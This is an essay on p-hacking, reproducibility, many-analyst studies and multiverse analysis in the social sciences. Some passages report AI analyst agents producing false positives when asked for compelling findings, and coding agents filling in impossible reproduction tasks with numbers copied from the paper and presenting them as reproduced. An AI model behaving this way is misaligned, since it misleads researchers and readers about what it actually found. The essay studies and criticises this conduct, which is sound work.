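### How much a significant result should change a reader's mind

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A well-designed test might detect a real effect 80 percent of the time (its power) and give a false positive 5 percent of the time. A significant result from that test has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 5 = 16.

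If 100 such studies look for a real effect and 100 look for one that doesn't exist, about 80 of the first group and 5 of the second will report a significant result. Of those 85 results, 80 are right, so a reader who began with even odds should be 94 percent confident that a significant result reflects a real effect.

If a search replaces the planned test, its effect on the ratio depends on how often it reports a significant result when there is no effect. For AI analysts (language-model agents that read data, write and run the analysis code, and report a conclusion), Gunsilius and colleagues measured this rate at 54 to 98 percent when they asked the agents for a compelling finding. The table also includes the four freedoms. Its last two columns are upper limits for the searches because they are calculated as if a search always finds something when an effect is real.

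| | Significant if the effect is real | Significant if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned test | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| Search, lowest AI rate | 100% | 54% | 1.85 | 65% |
| Search with the four freedoms | 100% | 61% | 1.65 | 62% |
| Search, highest AI rate | 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 50.5% |

If the reader had thought the claim only 10 percent likely beforehand, the planned test would raise confidence to 64 percent. The search with the 54 percent rate would raise it to 17 percent at most, and the search with the 98 percent rate would hardly change it.

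*The Certainty Bound (2026)* proves a general version of this for a researcher who tries one specification after another, stops at the first significant result and never publishes the failures. As the number of specifications grows without limit, the ratio falls to 1, and the result should not change what readers believe. With 80 percent power and independent tests, five tries lower the ratio from 16 to about 4.4, and twenty lower it to about 1.6. Specifications that share a dataset usually overlap, so in practice the same number of tries lowers the ratio less. The ratio stays above 1 if the researcher publishes some of the failures.

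These calculations are illustrative, because a search may report any of several findings and the table counts them all as "something significant". The ratio for one named finding can be higher. In the minimum-wage example, the analyst reports a significant result for teenagers in particular only about 4.9 percent of the time when there is no effect, so the search weakens the result only a little for a reader who already had good reason to suspect an effect on teenagers. A reader who thought of teenagers only because the paper mentioned them should start from lower odds, since the effect might as easily have turned up among adults. The table fits better when all the forks are different ways of testing one claim, such as whether to drop outliers or when to stop collecting data.

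There is also a principled disagreement about whether unreported failures matter. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach (2026)* discusses researchers who test twenty colours of jelly bean and find that only the green ones are linked to acne. On one view, the nineteen null results are evidence that jelly beans do not cause acne, so hiding them is misleading. On another, a null result is not evidence either way, so leaving it out hides nothing relevant. The second view is hard to accept if the headline is "jelly beans cause acne", since twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level will produce at least one false positive 64 percent of the time.

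### Why running the script does not help

A working script will reproduce a significant result whether it came from a planned test or from a search through 500 specifications. A successful rerun therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the 1.85 unchanged. A failed rerun would be informative, and a successful one rules out the errors and fabrications that reruns are good at catching, but the table above already assumes there were none.

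Checking the code line by line would not reveal the problem either. Gunsilius and colleagues took the final programs that AI analysts had written and ran them on fresh datasets with no effect. The programs gave false positives only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time, so they were sound, and the distortion came entirely from how the analysts had chosen them.

New data can expose a selected result when the original data cannot. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) describes a study in which Nosek, Spies and Motyl found that political extremists were more likely to see shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated it with a large new sample and a fixed analysis plan. The second study had a 99 percent chance of reaching significance if the first estimate was right, but its p-value was 0.59.

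### Whether published code exposes the search

Defenders of code sharing can reply that a script shows everyone which choices the author made, so critics can criticize the weak ones.

This works when the doubtful choice is visible in the script and the package contains what a critic needs to try the alternative. If the Beatles study had come with code, a reader could have noticed the odd adjustment for fathers' ages, deleted it and seen the p-value rise from 0.040 to 0.33. A critic who tries many alternatives and always gets the same answer also learns something valuable, because searching among analyses can do little harm if they all give the same result.

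But the script would not have shown how often the researchers had checked the results. The researchers could also have left out the third song. Simmons and colleagues note that a journal that lets authors drop a condition from the article would presumably let them drop it from the posted data too. They support open data but do not think it solves this problem, partly because few readers have time to download files and rerun analyses to find out which choices mattered.

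Readers can learn about rejected options only if someone records them. In *Conformal Kelly (2026)*, the author had an AI agent search for good configurations. The paper discloses that the agent scored about 200 of them. Its log has 47 rows, and the rest were scratch work inside individual experiments. Most papers have no log. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents (2026)* gives the example of a paper that reports results from one language model and never mentions that its authors also tested two others.

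*P-Hacking, Data Type and Data-Sharing Policy* (Brodeur, Cook and Neisser, 2022) tests whether openness deters selective analysis, using 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 articles in leading economics journals. It looks for a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance, which suggests that authors adjusted their analyses to reach it. Journals that required data sharing received more data, but the surplus was no smaller. One reason may be that only about 60 percent of articles under these policies came with full data and code, although a further analysis that allowed for this still found no effect. Sharing also deters authors only if they expect someone to check, and published replications are rare. The method would miss a search that ended far past the threshold.

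Even a complete log would not be enough to calculate a valid p-value. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed with the American Statistical Association that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers ran, but added that they also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had come out differently. The minimum-wage analyst's log would contain a single test on teenagers, with no sign that adults had been an option.

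## What large-scale reruns of published papers found

In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results of 110 articles could be reproduced and whether they held up under different analyses. The articles were from 2022 and 2023, and all came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85 percent of the published claims were reproducible. When teams of researchers reanalysed the same data in other ways, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their sign.

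The teams repaired broken file paths and installed missing software, and did not count these problems as failures. In the remaining 15 percent of cases, the data or code were incomplete, the code would not run, or it gave inconsistent results.

About a quarter of the articles had coding errors more serious than a broken path. The worst included large-scale duplication of observations and mislabeled treatment variables. Not every error changed a conclusion. Even if every article that failed to reproduce had a coding error, about a tenth of all the articles would have reproduced despite one. The true share is probably higher, because most packages lacked the raw data and cleaning code, so nobody could check those for errors.

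### How the teams chose their checks

The Institute for Replication, which led the project, recruited some teams through its editors and others for one-day events called replication games. Teams at the games picked an article from a list of about five in their field. Very few said they chose an article because they already had a view on whether it would hold up. Teams could run any checks they considered reasonable. The institute warned them against reverse specification searching, which is trying analyses until one overturns the result and reporting that one.

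The 72 percent is therefore a survival rate under the checks that these critics thought of and had time to run. It could differ from the survival rate across all defensible specifications, in either direction. It also depended on what the teams changed:

| What the team changed | Significant estimates reanalysed | Still significant, same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanatory variable | 160 | 78% |
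| Control variables | 973 | 78% |
| Estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| Sample | 966 | 64% |
| Outcome variable | 96 | 45% |

Whether to count the 71-minute bus trip is a choice of sample, and more than a third of the estimates lost their significance when choices of that kind were changed. Changes to the outcome variable removed significance more often, but there were only 96 of them, all in economics. Some of those changes also discard information, so an analyst who sorts incomes into "high" and "low" may lose a significant result even if the original conclusion was right.

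Effects that lost significance usually didn't vanish. The median reanalysis gave an effect 99 percent as large as the published one, and only about 7 percent of reanalyses reversed the sign. Published test statistics bunched just past the significance threshold, where a small loss of precision is enough to make a result insignificant. The reanalyses showed no bunching there, which Brodeur and colleagues consider strong evidence of publication bias. Only three articles lost all their significant results, though fewer than 4 percent kept them all.

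### Robustness and data availability

Brodeur and colleagues also asked whether articles with fuller replication packages were more robust. Six independent teams analysed the project's database and found no correlation between robustness and whether authors had provided raw data, partly processed data or the code that cleaned the data.

This result suggests that, once a package exists, its completeness is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is robust. It does not show that sharing data makes no difference, because the sample had no articles whose authors shared nothing. Virtually every package contained cleaned data and the code for the main results, and about 30 percent also contained the raw data. The comparison between more and less complete packages may also be biased. A critic without the raw data can't test the choices made in cleaning it, so articles with less complete packages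 may have looked more robust than they were because they faced fewer tests.

The checking team's experience mattered more, with more experienced teams finding lower robustness. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the 72 percent figure would have been lower if equally qualified teams had examined every article. They think experienced researchers are better at spotting weak points. Such researchers may also be better at finding an analysis that breaks a sound result.

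Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents re-estimate the main results of 324 finance papers that study the same 13 natural experiments, such as a change in trading rules that affected only some companies. The agents reproduced 42 percent of the main estimates. The rate was 46 percentage points higher when they could find the original data or code, and those papers' claims also held up better under alternative analyses.

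However, the agents found such materials for only 20 papers. For the others, they had to rebuild the data, often from newer versions of the databases, and imperfectly rebuilt data could make a claim look fragile. More careful researchers may also be more likely to share their files. The evidence shows that shared files help others reproduce a result, but not whether sharing makes the result itself more robust.

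### What happens when authors share less

The journals in Brodeur and colleagues' sample enforce sharing rules, so the sample is favourable. Miske and colleagues' companion study, in the same issue of *Nature*, is closer to the ordinary literature. They drew a random sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018, stratified across 62 journals. The study is part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE also ran a separate study of analytical robustness.

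Miske and colleagues found that only 144 papers, or 24 percent, had available data. For another 38, they could obtain the original sources and rebuild the dataset. They assessed 143 papers, and 53.6 percent reproduced precisely. Including results within their tolerance raises the figure to 73.5 percent, but counting the papers that nobody could check as failures lowers it to about 17.5 percent. That lower figure is the chance that a reader can verify a paper, and it is a poor measure of how many papers report their numbers correctly.

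Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

| Material available | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 88% | 75% |
| Authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| Data rebuilt from original sources | 38% | 11% |

Without code, analysts have to guess at steps the paper doesn't describe, so a mismatch may mean only that they guessed differently. Hardwicke and colleagues had the same problem with the 25 psychology articles with open-data badges that they checked. They reproduced nine without help and six more after the authors supplied information. Each of the other ten still had at least one number that was off by 10 percent or more, or lacked the information needed to finish the check. Articles left out details such as which statistical test the authors had run and which data they had excluded.

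Only 37 of the 789 numbers that Hardwicke and colleagues checked were still badly off at the end, and none of the discrepancies appeared to affect an article's conclusions. This is reassuring about arithmetic and transcription, but it isn't evidence that the results are robust, because the team had decided not to try alternative analyses, even where the original seemed poor or mistaken.

Brodeur and colleagues found that 85 percent of newer papers reproduced, compared with 53.6 percent in SCORE. The political scientist Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, sees this as a huge improvement, but much of it probably comes from more authors sharing their files, and less from the shared files working better. SCORE's 53.6 percent includes papers that came without code. Among SCORE papers with both data and code, 75 percent reproduced precisely and 88 percent at least approximately,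 which is not far from the 85 percent for newer papers.

Saunders also notes that the more reproducible fields did not do better when SCORE repeated studies with new data. Economics was among the most reproducible fields but had the lowest replication rate, 42.5 percent. Education had the highest, 63.1 percent, although almost none of its authors had shared data. Some fields had only 13 to 15 replicated papers, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

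### AI agents that rerun papers

Hardwicke and colleagues spent a median of seven hours per article on their checks, and Brodeur and colleagues' teams worked an average of 13 days, including the robustness checks. AI agents can now do the rerun itself without human help. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents received a paper's data and code, but not the paper, and had to report particular results. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93 percent of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62 percent. Claude Code fixed every broken path and missing package it encountered.

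These rates do not estimate how much of social science is reproducible, because all but ten of the benchmark's tasks use results that came out identically when humans ran the code three times. Those ten lacked essential data or code, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents recognised this in all ten when they had only the files.

Alizadeh and colleagues then gave the agents the published paper as well. In a further test, they added a confirmatory prompt asking the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". The table shows the share of correct answers on the ten impossible tasks, averaged over three runs.

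| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70% | 60% |

Claude Code's accuracy fell once it had the paper and did not fall further with the prompt, while most of Codex's drop came with the prompt. With only ten tasks, small differences mean little, but the failures were worrying because the agents filled gaps with numbers from the paper and presented them as reproduced. Codex's score on the whole benchmark rose from 62 to 74 percent with the paper and the prompt, mostly because it gave up less often. Someone who looked only at that score would have thought the prompt had made Codex a better checker.

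In early trials for *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that agents often copied a paper's results if they could see them. The team therefore hid the results and the original code. One model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, with the numbers removed, and the agents had to write new code from that description and the data. The Institute for Replication had already reproduced the replication packages for all 48 papers.

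The best agent's coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 91 percent of the time, while always guessing "positive" would have matched 68 percent of the time. Over 80 percent of the agent's coefficients fell within the published 95 percent confidence intervals. Kohler and colleagues put the cost at roughly $1 to $7.50 a paper and the time at 8 to 35 minutes, depending on the agent.

The largest source of errors was incomplete or inaccurate descriptions of methods in the papers. An AI agent assigned the causes, so the exact proportions are uncertain. One paper did not specify which number in its data stood for Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, but the correct number was 200. Another paper did not specify which version of a test statistic it reported. The first gap has one right answer, which a codebook would supply, but the second hides from readers that a choice was made at all.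 Rebuilding an analysis from its description can reveal such choices, whereas rerunning the original code only repeats them.

When reruns take little effort, journals can test every package before publication, which would catch the failures behind Brodeur and colleagues' 15 percent. But once nearly every paper passes, passing will no longer help readers tell strong papers from weak ones. Agents can also vary the analysis, as they did with the ten replication packages in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026).

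### The debt spreadsheet

Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on debt and growth shows how critics can use the file behind an analysis to question the choices in it. Herndon, Ash and Pollin tried to rebuild the paper's results from public data, but succeeded only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. The paper had reported average growth of −0.1 percent a year for countries with public debt above 90 percent of GDP. Herndon and colleagues' 2013 reanalysis put the figure at 2.2 percent.

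The spreadsheet formula stopped a few rows too early and left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted this mistake, which accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the gap.

The rest of the gap came mainly from choices that Reinhart and Rogoff defended. They had left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they had given each country equal weight, however many high-debt years it had. This left New Zealand with a single high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. That year counted as much as 19 years of British growth averaging 2.4 percent. With the missing years restored, New Zealand's average was 2.6 percent.

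Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had not yet checked the data for the missing years when they wrote the paper, and that weighting countries equally stops a few with long spells of high debt from dominating the average. The second point has some merit, because 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent observations, and equal weights make sense if the estimand is growth in a typical high-debt country. But one year is a very poor measure of New Zealand's experience, so a reader could accept equal weights and still reject the −0.1 percent figure.

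Herndon and colleagues still found lower growth at debt levels above 90 percent of GDP than at 60 to 90 percent, where growth averaged 3.2 percent. Neither the original spreadsheet nor its correction could show whether high debt slows growth or slow growth leads to high debt.

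## What happens when many analysts study the same data

In a many-analyst study, the organisers give many teams the same dataset and question. Each team cleans the data, picks a model and reports an estimate without knowing what most of the others found. This avoids much of the problem with reanalyses by critics, who already know the published answer and may look for an analysis that contradicts it. Because every team has the same data, differences between their answers come from their choices or mistakes, not from sampling chance.

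The organisers also usually give co-authorship to everyone who finishes, whatever they find, so the teams have less reason than ordinary researchers to search for a significant result.

### Red cards, brain scans and futures trading

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not.

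In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people who had accepted or refused a series of gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about how activity in particular brain regions changes with the size of a possible gain or loss. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. On one hypothesis 84 percent of teams reported a significant effect, and on three others almost none did. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent did, so what a reader concluded would have depended on which team wrote the paper.

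Some teams produced very similar intermediate maps of brain activity but gave different final answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the teams' maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. Yes-or-no answers can make teams look further apart than they are, because a result that barely misses the significance threshold counts the same as no effect.

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld et al., 2024) compared the estimates as well as the verdicts of 164 teams. The teams analysed 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies. They tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over time. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Menkveld and colleagues call the extra variation from analysts' differing choices the *nonstandard error*.

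The table shows the human teams' estimates of the yearly change in each quantity. The figures come from *AI “Errors”* (2026), in which Huang, Menkveld and Yu later gave the same task to AI agents. The interquartile range is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the estimates.

| Quantity | Median change per year | Interquartile range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1% | 6.7 |
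| Realised bid-ask spread (roughly, what dealers earn on a trade) | 0.0% | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3% | 1.2 |
| Realised bid-ask spread on clients' trades | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| Share of clients' trades made with market orders | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| Clients' relative trading revenue | 0.0% | 21.4 |

The teams agreed well about clients' share of volume, and at least half of them found a decline of 2 to 5 percent a year. To measure that share, a team has to decide little more than whether to count euros or contracts. "Market efficiency" is much less clearly defined. The organisers listed two ways to measure it and five time horizons, and with the other choices this made 1,440 possible specifications, compared with 288 for clients' share of volume. For both questions, about a third of the teams removed or capped outliers, which is the same kind of choice as whether to count the 71-minute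 bus trip.

Menkveld and colleagues found smaller nonstandard errors among teams whose work was more reproducible or earned higher ratings from reviewers. The spread also shrank when teams revised their work after feedback. Participants underestimated how much their results would differ.

### Immigration and support for the welfare state

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for providing such things as jobs, health care, housing and pensions. Later researchers have reused this study more than any other many-analyst study in work on bias.

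Every team began by reproducing a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan, which had used the 1996 and 2006 surveys from 17 countries and found no effect. The organisers then told the teams to extend the analysis however they thought best. They supplied five waves of the survey, from 1985 to 2016, and measures of immigration and economic conditions in each country.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports results from 71 of the teams, which estimated 1,253 models. The median team submitted 12. To make the models comparable, the organisers converted each result into the change in the probability that a person supports a programme when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. In a tenth of the estimates, support fell by 7 percentage points or more, and in another tenth it rose by 5 points or more. Most estimates were near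 zero. The 95 percent confidence interval included zero in about 58 percent of models, while about 25 percent gave a significant negative effect and 17 percent a significant positive one.

The teams also drew different conclusions. About 61 percent of their conclusions rejected the hypothesis, 26 percent supported it, and the rest were that it could not be tested with these data. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the study with AI agents, notes that the share of a team's tests supporting the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

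Breznau and colleagues coded more than a hundred analytic decisions to find out which ones caused the spread. These decisions and the researchers' characteristics together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the estimates. No single choice mattered much. Borjas and Breznau later found that combinations of five choices explained more of the differences between certain groups of teams:

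- **Outcome:** whether to combine the questions about jobs, health and other programmes into one score.
- **Immigration:** whether to use the *stock* of immigrants (the share of the population born abroad) or the *flow* (net migration in a year).
- **Countries:** whether to include every country in the survey.
- **Years:** whether to include the 2016 wave.
- **Model:** whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for variation between countries and years.

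Some of these choices change the question. A country can have a large, long-settled immigrant population and few new arrivals, or the reverse. Analysts who use the stock of immigrants test whether people who live among many immigrants support welfare less, while those who use the flow test whether rapid arrivals reduce support. Someone who says "immigration reduces support for social programmes" could mean either. Adding countries changes whom the answer describes. The choice of multilevel model is more technical, and some versions are arguably better than others.

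### Whether researchers' views affected their results

Before the teams saw the data, the organisers asked each researcher how immigration laws in their country should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7 percent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member chose 1 or 2. This gave 31 pro-immigration teams, 9 anti-immigration teams and 31 moderate ones.

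The average estimate was +0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The raw gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.033, or about 3 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The groups differed more in how often they found large effects. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9 percent were negative and significant, compared with 2.8 percent of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

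After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size, statistical skill and experience with the topic, the gap grew to 0.085 (p = 0.008). That is enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. They calculated that the five choices accounted for 68 percent of the gap, or 54 percent when they measured teams' views another way. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices that tended to give the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that tended to give the most positive.

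The original study concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results, but its main analysis adjusted for the models that teams chose. If researchers' views affect results by influencing which model they choose, this adjustment removes that effect from the estimate. Borjas and Breznau are right that the original analysis could not settle whether researchers' views affected the results.

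Other participants had also rated each team's design without seeing its results. They gave moderate teams the highest average score and pro-immigration teams the lowest. Borjas and Breznau interpret this as evidence that ideology harmed the quality of the research. But they acknowledge that the raters may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

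In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2026) reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion. They report that the way Borjas and Breznau coded a variable effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Once they corrected what they call a coding error, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper Breznau co-wrote on the same data.

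The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* attributes the exclusion of the four teams to how academic disciplines were categorized. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams with similar backgrounds, and each of the four was the only team in its category, so it had no comparison. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on how finely one thinks disciplines should be divided. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, say that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing in the critique requires them to correct their conclusions.

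Borjas and Breznau tried 883 alternative models and found an effect of ideology in 88 percent of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close relatives of it. An analyst can run many models and still make the most important choices the same way in nearly all of them.

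The evidence that ideology affected the estimates is weak. The raw gap is small and becomes large only after an adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau give a good reason for this adjustment, since training could influence both a researcher's politics and their methods, but they don't explain why it should reveal such a large effect. There were only nine anti-immigration teams, and one member with that view was enough to put a team in that group. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory and say that they cannot draw firm causal conclusions, because researchers' views weren't randomly assigned. They also have no record of which models the teams tried and discarded, so they can't tell whether anyone was steering towards a preferred answer.

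### A broader sample of published claims

If organisers choose questions on which they expect analysts to disagree, research will look less robust than it is. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew 100 studies from the SCORE programme's random sample of papers. They recruited at least five reanalysts for one claim from each study, which gave 504 reanalyses. SCORE had already tested whether 91 of the 100 studies were reproducible, and any study that failed was left out. The project therefore mostly measured how robust conclusions are when the original numbers reproduce.

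Each reanalyst received the paper and its data, analysed the claim as they thought best, and reported a single conclusion. Each then produced one statistic that Aczel and colleagues could compare with a particular number in the paper.

To compare results from different tests, Aczel and colleagues converted them to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of values within the groups). If bus trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and a new route saves 4 minutes on average, d is 0.4. Aczel and colleagues counted a reanalysis as matching if its d was within 0.05 of the original, which for the bus route means a saving of 3.5 to 4.5 minutes.

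Only 34 percent of the reanalyses matched by this standard. With a margin four times as wide, which would accept a saving of 2 to 6 minutes, 57 percent did. The conclusions agreed more often than the numbers:

| Reanalyst's conclusion | Share of the 504 reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Same as the original | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 2% |

All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half agreed in 80. If every claim had been equally robust and five reanalysts had each independently agreed 74 percent of the time, they would have been unanimous in about 22 studies. The higher number observed suggests that some claims are much more robust than others.

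The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. The average d was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the medians were 0.43 and 0.35. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Some shrinkage is unsurprising because the original papers had reported the sampled claims as statistically significant, and an analysis that happens to give a large effect is more likely to reach significance.

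Reanalyses supported the original claim more often for experiments than for observational studies, by 13 percentage points. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets a treatment, usually at random, whereas in an observational study they record what happened without controlling it. Random assignment provides a comparison group, so analysts have fewer decisions to make about which other differences to adjust for. All reanalysts supported the original claim in nearly half the experimental studies, but in fewer than a third of the observational ones.

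Larger samples did not make results more robust, which makes sense because collecting more data reduces sampling error but doesn't determine which variables an analyst should include.

The numbers could be too high or too low. Aczel and colleagues could include only studies with obtainable data, and researchers who share data may differ from those who don't. The reanalysts chose which studies to work on, and access to the original paper may have drawn them towards its method. But scientists have an incentive to find something new, so some may have looked for a different answer. Five analyses per study are too few to show the full spread, and the conversion to Cohen's d relies on assumptions that don't always hold.

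### How much a clear question helps

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue that results in the red-card study varied mainly because the research question was vague. The teams interpreted it differently and so chose different designs.

Suppose that dark-skinned players were more likely to be defenders, and that defenders got more red cards. A team studying whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall should not adjust for position, but a team studying whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently should. Both teams could analyze the data correctly and report different numbers. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed the quantity to be estimated and used causal reasoning to decide what to adjust for, the results varied only within a narrow range.

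This is good evidence that the question mattered in the red-card study. But the narrow range came from two researchers who agreed on what to estimate and which alternatives were reasonable, so it doesn't show that independent teams given the same estimand would agree as closely.

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Pörtner, 2025), 146 teams each did the same task three times under increasingly tight instructions. They estimated how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the probability of working full-time among people born in Mexico. DACA is a US programme that gave temporary work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

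In the first stage, the teams downloaded a large national survey and chose their own design. In the second, the organisers specified which people to treat as eligible and which to use for comparison. In the third, the organisers also supplied a cleaned dataset. The table gives the width of the middle half of the estimates, with more precise estimates weighted more heavily.

| Stage | Spread of estimates (percentage points) | Spread of sample sizes (people) | Teams with a significant effect |
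|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of design | 3.1 | 295,187 | 78% |
| Specified comparison groups | 4.0 | 29,144 | 60% |
| Specified groups and cleaned data | 2.4 | about 0 | 64% |

Specifying the comparison did not bring the estimates closer together, mainly because many teams did not implement it exactly. Fewer than a third constructed the eligible group exactly as instructed. Some included people who had arrived at age 16, although the rule required arrival before their 16th birthday. A few confused the codes for veterans and non-veterans. Teams that got every detail right tended to report estimates closer to those of the third stage.

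Once everyone had the same cleaned data, the spread of estimates was about a quarter smaller than in the first stage. None of the organisers' planned tests found a statistically significant fall in variance between stages. Every stage had a few extreme estimates, which make a change in variance hard to detect. The best estimate from this experiment is that fixing the comparison and cleaning the data removes about a quarter of the disagreement, but the true figure could be quite different.

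It might be larger for a vaguer question. Even in the first stage, Huntington-Klein and Pörtner had specified the population, the outcome and the years, so the teams had less room to misunderstand each other than in the red-card study. The finance results also suggest this, since the teams agreed much more about clients' share of volume than about market efficiency. But those questions also differed in difficulty, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of clarity.

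Tighter instructions also raised the median estimate, weighted in the same way, from 2.6 percentage points in the first stage to 5.1 in the third. In the first stage, some teams compared eligible people with almost everyone in the survey, including people very unlike them. The organisers also accidentally left out one eligibility rule, about education or military service, which they added in the second stage. The first-stage estimates were fairly close together partly because many teams answered a slightly different question in similar ways.

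In the third stage, the teams still had to choose which control variables to use, how to enter them into the model and how to calculate standard errors. Their typical standard error was 1.8 points, which implies an interquartile range of about 2.4 points if each team had analysed its own new sample in the same way. The analysts' remaining choices therefore produced about as much disagreement as sampling chance would have.

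Weak analysis also accounts for some of the spread. Teams in the DACA study made plain errors. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner paid each team $2,000 for finishing, whatever the quality of its work. This may have encouraged some to do the minimum, although the two researchers found no sign that people signed up just for the money. In the finance study, Huang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about market efficiency to teams that calculated daily percentage changes and then scaled them up to a year, a method they show is biased.

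But filtering out weaker analysts does not make the rest agree. Aczel and colleagues found no clear relationship between reanalysts' self-rated statistical expertise and whether they matched the original result, though most rated themselves highly. Analyses that reviewers rated medium quality confirmed the original conclusion somewhat more often than those rated high quality. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner found that neither experience nor a round of peer review consistently affected the estimates, whereas feedback narrowed the spread in the finance study.

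## What running every defensible analysis shows

Many-analyst studies are expensive and cover only the choices the teams happen to make. A researcher working alone can study the same problem with a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of choices.

### Listing the forks

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, introduced the method under the name "multiverse analysis". They used data from a 2013 study in which Durante, Rae and Griskevicius linked women's attitudes to the menstrual cycle. Single women near peak fertility were less religious than other single women, and the pattern was reversed among women in relationships. In the first of two surveys, with 275 women, the p-value for this difference was 0.012.

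To get that number, the researchers had to sort women into groups using dates and questionnaire answers. Steegen et al. found five steps in this process where more than one choice was defensible. Where possible, they took the options from Durante's other papers, so that she would have little reason to call them unreasonable. Four of the five definitions of high and low fertility came from those papers, and the fifth came from the 2013 study itself.

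| Fork | Options in the first survey |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 2 |
| Which women count as single | 3 |
| Whether and how to exclude women with unusual cycle lengths | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

Multiplying the options gives 180 specifications. Some are inconsistent, such as those that use a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to exclude her but her calculated cycle length to estimate when her next period will start. Removing these left 120. Only seven, including the published analysis, gave a significant result.

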